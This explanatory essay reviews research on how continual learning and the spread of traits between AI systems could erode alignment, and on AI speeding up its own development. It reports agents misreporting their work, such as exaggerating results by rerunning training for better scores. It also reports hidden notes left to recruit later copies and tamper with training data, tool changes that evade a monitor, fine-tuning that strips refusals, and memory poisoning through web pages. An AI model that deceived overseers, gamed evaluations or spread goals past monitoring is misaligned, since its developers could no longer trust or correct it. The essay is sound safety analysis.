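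They also wrote 40 short histories for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history showed which actions had earned good ratings, and was followed by a new request for which the same action would be wrong. One medical agent had learned that reassurance pleased patients, so it suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Leading models made this kind of mistake in more than 60% of cases, but never without the histories. This shows that misleading experience can override a model's judgement. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, it doesn't show how often real work provides such experience.

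In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied a milder failure. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool for mathematics, then gave it simple problems and kept a record of its results in the context. Using the tool lowered the score by 0.5 points compared with answering directly. A correct answer scored 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by about 42 percentage points on a simple problem, or 10 on a hard one.

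The model reasonably learned to answer simple problems without the tool, but it also began skipping the tool on hard ones. After five rounds, its tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. Accuracy fell less in the same model without the special training, from 54.8% to 50.3%. Han and colleagues describe this as experience overriding alignment, although failing to use a coding tool is very different from pursuing a harmful goal.

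Memories that an agent stores as text are easier to correct than its weights because people can read them. But deleting a note doesn't delete the rules, tools and later notes that the agent based on it. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well developers can repair these further effects. *DriftGuard* points out that attackers can also plant memories, for example through the text of a web page that the agent reads.

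### Counting changes between corrections

If an agent writes 50 memories a day and its developers examine and correct it every 60 days, it undergoes 3,000 lasting changes per correction (50 × 60). With daily corrections, it would undergo 50. A frozen model without memory undergoes no lasting changes, however many people use it, although its surroundings can still change.

Most memories would be trivial, such as the location of a file. But suppose 1 in 1,000 leads to unwanted behaviour, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so before the next correction is

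1 − 0.999^(number of memories)

This is about 95% for 3,000 memories and 5% for 50. Correcting the agent more often therefore helps even if it learns just as fast, as long as the developers can find the harmful memory.

Small changes might also build up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent which loses 1% of its remaining compliance with safety rules in each round of self-modification will have lost about 40% after 50 rounds (1 − 0.99^50). This assumes that the rate of loss stays constant and that nobody repairs any of the damage.

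Real changes can be much less regular. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 and much worse by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the conclusion that refunds lead to high ratings, which changed its behaviour more than all its earlier memories had.

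Pope's estimate of the speed of culture has the same weakness as the figure of 3,000, because both count steps that differ enormously in importance. The count measures how many chances a system has to change before anyone intervenes, but not how much its behaviour will change.

### Comparing agents that change with agents that do not

To find out whether an agent with a memory failed at a task because of its own changes or because the task was hard, researchers need to give the same task to an otherwise identical agent that has not changed. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEABench* with the models Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They created a fictional person with emails, calendars, and bank and health records, and gave each agent a series of ordinary tasks as that person's assistant. After feedback, the agent could change either its standing instructions, its way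 of handling memory or its tools. The researchers then stopped further changes and set new tasks in which habits from the earlier ones might do harm.

An AI agent preparing for someone's medical appointment may need details from a calendar, an insurance record and several emails. It might learn from this to always gather everything it can find, and later send some of those details to the person's employer.

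The agents that changed completed more of the later tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the unchanged agents never did. The test results don't measure how common such failures are, because the researchers had used an automatic search to find tasks on which only the changed agent would fail. Across all the tasks that the search tried, the changed agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones in 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, but the search may still have widened the difference.

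Changes to tools led to more failures than changes to instructions or memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Failures caused by tools are also harder to catch. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning stopped about 90% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. The monitor stopped fewer of these because the reasoning could look harmless while the flaw was in the code.

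### Weight updates

If an agent writes down that refunds please customers, a developer can find the note and delete it. The same lesson can be harder to find and remove when the agent learns it through weight updates, because it may be spread across many weights without any label linking it to refunds.

Even training on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained small open models on 100 ordinary, harmless examples of following instructions. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of harmful requests before this training and 75.4% after it. Its score on a test of general knowledge also fell from 68.6% to 55%, so the training was harsh enough to damage other abilities. A gentler method, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, kept unsafe answers at 2.4% after 100 examples,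 but they rose to 44.8% after 5,000.

The models seem to have kept their ability to recognise harmful requests. When the researchers copied the last layer's activity from a version that still refused into one that no longer did, the second version regained 97% of its original preference for refusing. Training on ten examples of refusals reduced unsafe answers to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that the harmless training had broken the link between recognising harm and refusing. A broken link of this kind is closer to a human drive that no longer has its usual effect than to the loss of a drive.

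How much safety a model loses in further training depends partly on the examples used. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that most of the loss comes from the examples with the largest gradients, which change the model's weights the most. Leaving them out preserved safety much better, and the model still learned its new task. Guo and colleagues tried avoiding examples that conflicted with the model's safety training, but more than half of harmful requests still succeeded.

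An agent that learns from its own work may have no one choosing its examples. Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model became less safe. Over the 200 training steps the researchers tracked, safety declined gradually, whereas the customer service agent had changed suddenly. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its original level.

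It is unclear why recovery was so much easier for Guo and colleagues. The two teams used different models, tests and kinds of training. Guo and colleagues studied only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the damage and the easy repair may not occur in the leading models, which are much larger.

### How work could change an agent's values

An agent that stops refusing harmful requests hasn't necessarily gained a new goal. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a 2026 series on continual learning, describes two ways in which working could change what a single agent pursues. (It also discusses the spread of values between agents.)

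An AI system can change after release if it continues to train on tasks that its developer did not choose. Before release, developers can remove exercises that reward dishonesty and add others that reward good conduct. If an agent keeps learning at work, its job becomes further training, aimed at doing the job well. The essay compares this with how lawyers who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may become more manipulative.

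This could happen even if nobody rewards bad behaviour directly. A sales agent, for example, might learn to flatter customers if flattery tends to come with more orders. The customer service agent that learned to give refunds is a small example, although it learned through its memory rather than through changes to its weights.

How far an agent could drift would depend on how its developers limit the updates. They might let it store only short notes, or regularly repeat some of the training that gave it its original character. According to the essay, the risk is much greater if updates can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version developers tested, and if nobody can read what has changed.

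The second way an AI system could change after training is through reflection. People who think carefully about their values sometimes replace many separate intuitions with one general principle. The essay's example is someone who starts with ordinary moral views and becomes a utilitarian, someone who cares mainly about maximising welfare. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this process value systematization. It could lead an agent to care about animals as well as people, which many would welcome, or to adopt an extreme view that almost everyone would find appalling.

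An agent might reflect in this way when its goals conflict, as when an honest answer would also be harmful. It might also do so when it faces a situation in which people have no settled preferences, or when it changes its mind about something its values depend on, such as what consciousness is. Developers may also encourage reflection because they think it makes good values more stable. In the published principles for its Claude models, for example, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse its own values after careful thought.

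One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. A delivery robot can look for a better route without considering whether people should have parcels. The essay replies that planning often involves deciding whether to pursue a smaller goal along the way, so a capable agent will already know how to question goals. It acknowledges that this ability might not extend to the agent's most basic goals, and that several researchers disagree with its view of what triggers value systematization.

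Memory makes reflection matter more, because an agent can save its conclusions and act on them later. But the essay supports this second route with arguments rather than experiments. The memory experiments mostly show an agent applying a useful rule where it doesn't belong, which is simpler than reflection. The case for the first route is stronger, since researchers have observed agents picking up bad habits from what earned good ratings.

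Which route matters more may depend on whether future agents learn through notes or weights. According to the essay, readable notes could be enough for most office jobs, but the hardest research might require weight updates. It quotes Byrnes, who doubts that language models, without human input, could ever invent one new field after another as people have. Byrnes argues that doing so would require weight updates, because centuries of new ideas could not all fit in the context. On that view, agents that only write notes could pick up bad habits but would not surprise their developers as Ev's humans surprised her.

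### Possible benefits

Continual learning could also make AI safer. The essay names four possible benefits, one of which is that agents able to learn on the job could automate some safety research, though it doesn't explain this one further. The other three are:

- **More to inspect.** Memories written in ordinary language would show developers what an agent has learned, as well as what it is thinking at the moment.
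- **Faster correction.** If an agent misbehaved in a new situation, developers could quickly teach it to do better. This might work more reliably than adding another instruction.
- **Better explanations.** An agent that remembers what it did could give a fuller account of its reasons, if it is honest.

The second benefit would directly shorten the correction interval, but according to the essay, a method that helps agents learn their jobs may work less well for teaching them good values. A commenter adds that an agent's choice of what to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because the choice is harder to fake. This would be less true if the agent knew its developers were reading its notes.

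## Transmission of learned behaviour between AI systems

The customer service agent that learned to give refunds kept the lesson in its own memory. People can pass on what they learn, and AI systems could too, through shared memory files, messages, training on each other's outputs, or online text that later models train on.

### Shared memory files

Agents that share a memory can read each other's notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives an early example, in which several copies of Claude Code work on one project and read the same file of instructions. The file preserves the text exactly, but the agent that wrote a note may have misunderstood what happened, and another agent may apply the note in the wrong place. A note spreads if software often adds it to agents' contexts and the agents act on it or repeat it in their own notes.

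The single agent in the earlier illustration wrote 3,000 memories between corrections. If 10,000 agents each write 50 entries a day to a shared memory for the same 60 days, they write 30 million (10,000 × 50 × 60). A kind of harmful entry that arises once in 10 million is as likely to appear among those 30 million as one that arises once in 1,000 was among the single agent's 3,000.

A bad entry in a shared memory could reach all 10,000 agents, while one in a separate memory could mislead only the agent that wrote it. The agents would write the same number of entries either way. The number of agents a shared entry reaches depends on what they look up. A note about an obscure software error may never come up again, while a rule about how to treat customers could come up thousands of times a day.

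*Memory Contagion* (2026) tested whether the biases of whoever rates an agent's work can reach later agents through stored memories. The biases spread even when only 20% of the memories were biased, mainly because of what the memories contained rather than how the software selected them. However, bias towards authority did not spread in any of the 15 runs.

Undoing a bad memory entry is harder once other agents have read it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that researchers rarely test whether a deletion reaches every copy those agents have made. Agents can also pass messages outside the memory. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) considers an agent that cannot achieve a harmful goal now but writes it down for a later agent that has no such goal. The first agent could leave the message in an ordinary project file, so checking or disabling the memory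 would not necessarily stop the later agent from reading it.

### Text published online

Developers train new models partly on text from the internet, and earlier models wrote a growing share of that text. Learned behaviour passes through this text much less exactly than through a memory file, because a model absorbs general patterns from an enormous amount of text. It also passes slowly, since a new model has to be trained before the text can affect it. Which behaviours spread depends on what people and agents publish and on what developers choose to include in the training data.

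Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Developers can therefore improve later models by adding documents of the second kind to the training data, although the study does not show how strongly ordinary online text affects models.

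People sometimes do the copying. The writer Adele Lopez has described chatbot characters, called "spiral personas", that persuade users to post prompts online so that other users can recreate the same character.

If each generation of models learns from the last one's writing, a small quirk could in principle grow. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humans, and had it write new training examples. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these examples and repeated the process. In the version that used free-form documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

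Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one set of runs with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but almost disappeared when it learned from 26. Where traits did grow, the writing usually got worse, and one model with very strong superstitious optimism ended up producing mostly emojis. These experiments used far less text than real training does, but they give little reason to expect quirks to grow by accident through online text alone.

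### Training on another model's outputs

Developers also deliberately train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Because developers choose the teacher, its behaviour spreads if they find its outputs useful. A single teacher can have any number of students.

Roe and colleagues found that traits could grow reliably in a different kind of training, where each round started from the previous model's weights and rewarded answers like that model's own. When each round restarted from the original model, most of the growth disappeared. Keeping the weights let small changes accumulate, as human knowledge does through culture.

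A student can also pick up traits that its training data never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
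3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The student and teacher usually have to start from the same model or a very similar one. Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one case, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

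*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the main result but found essentially no effect in one model, Ministral. Students also copy their teachers imperfectly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher with one favourite colour can make a student favour a different one. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that students can acquire more complex abilities this way but always perform worse than their teachers.

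*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of a model. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same model, trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The first teacher mentioned owls every time it had to choose an animal. Its students did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. After the first step, the rate fell by about 10% per generation on average. Without the standard instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed the change, so a test of behaviour alone could miss an inherited trait.

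### Direct exchange among agents

Agents can also influence each other through messages while their weights stay fixed. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents. Two agents at a time each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points otherwise. Each agent had access only to its last five rounds and had no information that it belonged to a group. In three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds.

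Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a simpler test with the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 first chose M about 51% of the time. They nearly always kept a letter after a match and switched after a failure. But they reacted slightly differently to equivalent histories of Q and M, so by the third round they chose M 56% of the time, and its share kept growing in later rounds. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed which letter the group would prefer.

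The researchers then added agents that always chose the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Beliefs are harder to pass on than letters, because agents can judge whether a belief makes sense. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that whether an agent accepts a claim depends on how plausible the claim is, how reliable its source seems, and what the agent already believes. Once a belief was established in a group, removing it was harder than preventing it would have been.

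Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tried to spread ideologies through a team of six coding agents. They instructed one agent to promote an idea by message and counted another agent as converted if its own memory file advocated the idea at the end. A call for AI to dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Concern for whales spread more easily, and one team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up a project on underwater microphones in addition to its coding.

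The researchers had refined the first agent's instructions over many rounds to make the ideas spread, so these results show what is possible rather than what usually happens. Even so, a brief warning about such ideas made agents almost completely immune to them.

### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Agents there produced a lobster-themed religion. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied the network when it had about 2.6 million agents. They found that agents interacted often but barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and no agent stayed influential for long. The average topic of posts soon stabilised, though individual posts remained varied. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared memory.

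*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found more influence. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts then drifted away from the characters their owners had given them. They also adopted the customs of particular forums and objected when others broke them. The two studies measured somewhat different things, and an agent can adopt a forum's customs without changing what it writes about. But their findings seem to conflict on whether feedback changes the content of posts.

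*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites research in which an agent's behaviour depended mostly on a file describing its personality and much less on social feedback. If so, copying or editing these files could change agents more than anything they read on the network.

### Generations of agents

In experiments, researchers have let successful agents pass on their strategies or instructions. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one player gives up some of its resources and another receives twice as much. The six richest agents moved on to the next generation, and six new agents read their strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation grew on average among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not grow reliably among those running Gemini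 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly among those running GPT-4o.

Small early differences seem to have mattered. Cooperation rose sharply in three of the five Claude groups, where the first generation gave away 50 to 54% on average. It failed in the other two, which started at 44% and 47%. However, Claude may have tended to write more generous strategies each time, whether or not generous agents had done well.

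*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that helps to separate these explanations. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 100 units for each answer to an arithmetic problem. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged one unit for each token, or piece of text, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a rewritten copy of a successful agent's. In the comparison groups, they replaced agents at random.

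| Market | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the token market, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt after five rounds. An agent that used 160 tokens lost 60 units per round and lasted 17 rounds, even if all its answers were wrong. Instructions that led to short answers therefore spread, and accuracy collapsed because the model needed to write out its working to answer correctly.

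The agents did not know the rules of the market, received no feedback and had no memory. The change happened over 25 rounds, without any training updates. Anyone who rewards cheap agents and copies their instructions could therefore produce careless agents without meaning to.

### Values that favour their own spread

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that values which motivate an AI to influence its future copies are especially likely to spread. An agent with a long-term goal benefits if later copies share that goal, because they can continue the work, whereas an agent that cares only about its current task has no reason to change what later copies want. Even if few agents have such a long-term goal at first, it could still spread because those agents are more likely than others to leave notes promoting it. Mallen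 considers many goals of this kind dangerous because they could motivate AI systems to seek power over their developers.

In Mallen's example, an AI dislikes how its company treats AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this, but occasionally it leaves a note for later copies in a memory that people cannot read. As more copies take up the cause, they might eventually tamper with the training data of future models. Tests before release could miss this because developers can't easily reproduce a memory built up over months of work.

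If each agent stops after one task, a goal can last only if agents pass it on to later ones. If each carrier passes it to 1.2 later agents on average, one carrier leads to about 9,000 after 50 rounds. Agents with a motive to recruit gain more recruits, but the *Mind Viruses* experiment suggests that the number can stay low when agents find an idea harmful or have been warned.

A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that the spread of values through written memories makes deployment more dangerous than training. The commenter argues that selection among these memories is probably weaker than selection in reinforcement learning, so if training did not produce a power-seeking model, memories probably won't either. The commenter expects sloppy work and cheating on tasks to spread first, and thinks it would be very hard to find text that turned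 a current model into a schemer.

The reply is that training tasks usually have no lasting consequences, whereas an agent at work may return to the same project tomorrow, so it has more reason to think about what its later copies will do. The commenter accepts this but still thinks dangerous written memories are unlikely.

In a follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen cites a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. This shows that a strange trait can spread during deployment, but not that an AI was trying to recruit its copies. Mallen thought dangerous spread was still quite unlikely because the models of the time were unreliable and poor at secrecy and long-term planning, but expected the risk to grow as models improved in these areas.

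### Differences from human culture

A company can delete a shared memory and restart its agents from weights it has already tested, whereas nobody can remove an idea from every human mind. The company can also divide the memory, so that with ten separate memories, a bad entry would reach 1,000 of the 10,000 agents instead of all of them. Mallen also suggests monitoring the others with a copy of the model that has no access to the memory, although this copy might miss problems it lacked the context to understand.

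*Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* points out that misaligned behaviour has to pass through something observable, such as a memory file or a public message, so developers could monitor it. But people could not read 30 million entries, and an AI that found a harmful idea persuasive might not report it. The subliminal learning experiments with number lists also show that a filter can remove every mention of a trait without stopping its transmission. A company that filters online text out of its training data still can't delete that text from the internet.

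Copies of a model have identical weights, so each new copy starts with the same character. If that character resists a harmful idea, the idea has to overcome the same resistance in each one. But if the model is susceptible, an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the rest. A company running 10,000 copies of it might therefore have no sceptics, whereas a human population usually includes people who find a popular idea unconvincing.

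## AI systems that help build their successors

Notes and messages can change what an AI system does, but its abilities improve mainly when developers train a new underlying model. AI systems now help with that work too.

Human culture never did anything comparable. It changed people's surroundings, but as Byrnes points out in the comments on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, we have basically the same brains as our ancestors who made stone tools 100,000 years ago. To do what AI systems are beginning to do, those ancestors would have had to breed more intelligent children, who could then have bred even more intelligent children.

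AI systems already carry out whole stages of building new models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol handled Luna's post-training, the later stages of training, from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models could handle the incremental work between major new ideas, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but that no system could yet design its own successor without human help.

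The speed gap that might matter here is between capability research, which makes AI systems better at tasks, and alignment research, which tries to make them pursue what their developers intend. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every year, and alignment researchers need a year to learn how to make each one safe. If AI doubles the pace of capability research but doesn't speed up alignment research, eight generations will arrive in four years, and the researchers will have learned how to make only four of them safe.

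This example assumes that each generation needs new alignment methods. If the old methods mostly keep working, alignment research can be slower without falling behind.

### Whether alignment methods carry over

Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that alignment techniques usually keep working when AI capabilities advance. The essay lists eight techniques and eleven recent advances, and Pope expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. For example, developers could keep training models on human ratings of their answers in much the same way after researchers found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

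Some advances do cause problems. If a new design lets a model look up documents as it writes, developers may have to readjust the training on ratings and keep track of an extra component. Pope expects ordinary engineering to solve such problems, especially if developers try to keep old methods working, which past researchers did not try to do. The main exception is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because a new design may work differently inside and need different tools.

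Pope also thinks that this kind of feedback loop leaves room for experiments. Researchers can apply a current capability advance and measure whether a current alignment method gets worse. Human appetites evolved without any such test of how they would work in a supermarket.

How reassuring this is depends on what the AI researchers change. Pope thinks a model's values depend largely on its training data and little on its design. Training a model to act in a certain way mostly makes it act similarly in similar situations, which is fairly predictable. The long-term effects of training each model on the previous one's outputs are harder to predict. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, traits rarely grew from one model to the next, which is mildly reassuring.

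A commenter on Byrnes's review supports Pope's conclusion for a different reason. If each model is only about 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next. The commenter warns that AI systems improving themselves, particularly without people involved, could undermine this argument by increasing the gap in capability between one model and the next.

Byrnes replies that evidence from existing models cannot settle whether alignment methods will work on later systems. The methods have kept working from one system to the next while those systems relied on people to judge new ideas and build on them. Byrnes expects later systems to do this without close human involvement, and nobody has tested whether current methods would still work then.

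Many people hope that AI will speed up alignment research as well. Byrnes is willing to assume that AI tools will make alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive. But a tenfold gain, or an AI that replaces the researchers altogether, would require a system that develops new ideas on its own. Researchers need to know how to align such a system before they can trust its alignment work, so Byrnes calls the plan a "chicken-and-egg error".

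Developers might avoid the circle by moving in small steps, using a system they can still supervise to help align a slightly stronger one. This can work only if AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous, and if people can tell whether its research is good.

### The pace of capability research

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explains most of the increase. The amount of code has grown much more, with Anthropic reporting that its contributors add eight times as much per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, uses that figure to estimate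 that coding agents have plausibly made each researcher a little more than twice as productive.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from the findings of a METR report that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

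The doubling may have another cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links an acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same gain later. If AI assistance were the main cause, we might expect the improvement in OpenAI's models to have sped up a second time.

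OpenAI's own figures do show a second acceleration, but on a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text before any post-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

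A lower loss means better prediction. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining itself could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

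But OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This fits the odd shape of the record, in which the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data.

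Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a break with no matching break in two broader capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

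### Testing AI as a researcher

Trends like these cannot show directly what AI contributed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to match a recent human discovery they had not seen, a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours each on specialised chips.

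Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and the improvement seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Repeating runs this way can make a useless method look good. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

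Two newer models probably had the discovery in their training data but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the human method, without attribution. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. In another set of research runs, by the company Prime Intellect, models differed widely in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

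These tests are consistent with METR's finding of a twofold speed-up, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can save researchers a great deal of time without making discoveries itself. But the tests suggest that people were still supplying most of the important ideas in 2026, at least in the kind of research tested.

The acceleration could continue only if its effects feed back strongly enough. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

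1. More capable models do more research work.
2. This work increases the total research effort.
3. The extra effort produces more capable models.

Davidson finds the evidence for the first stage much stronger than expected. The second stage is less certain because computing power limits how many new ideas researchers can test. Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled without hitting this limit, but it could still matter later. Davidson therefore considers runaway acceleration more likely than before but far from inevitable.

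### Whether alignment research speeds up too

METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up concerns Anthropic's capabilities, so it doesn't show whether alignment research has become faster too. Coding agents should help alignment research somewhat, because alignment researchers also write code and run experiments. If the agents made them about twice as productive, as Kwa estimates for Anthropic's researchers, the gain would be larger than the roughly 50% Byrnes allows for, but far short of tenfold.

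The exaggerated results in the Epoch AI test are a concern for both capability and alignment research. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which makes the AI less useful. In capability research, developers will probably notice that a training method doesn't work when the next model fails to improve. They could take much longer to notice that an alignment method only seems to work, and in the meantime they might rely on it to control a more capable model.

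Checking also takes up much of the time that AI saves, and more of it when results are harder to check. Suppose agents do ten weeks of a researcher's work in one week, but the researcher then needs four weeks to check it. The project takes five weeks instead of ten, so it goes only twice as fast.

### Failures that are hard to measure

AI agents should be most useful for alignment failures that researchers can already measure. To measure flattery, for example, a researcher can have a user state a wrong answer and count how often the model agrees. An agent can then try a hundred ways of training the model and keep the one with the lowest count, without needing to know in advance which will work.

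Researchers cannot count other failures this way. They cannot safely give an AI real power over a country to find out whether it would give the power back. They also cannot observe now how a model's values would change after years of reflection and new discoveries. An agent working on these problems has to judge whether an argument or an indirect test is convincing. Byrnes notes that no outside check can settle such questions with the certainty that proof-checking software provides in mathematics.

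A test can also stop measuring the failure it was designed to detect. A study in METR's *Notes* compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart. The models often notice that the setting looks fake or that a task is bait. If a model deceives people less often when it recognises a test, a training method that strengthens this habit would lower the measured rate of deception while leaving the model just as deceptive in real use. An agent searching for the method with the lowest measured rate could choose this one without anyone intending it.

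Fixing the measurable failures quickly helps only so much if the others take as long as before. If AI makes a share m of alignment work f times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − m) + m/f)

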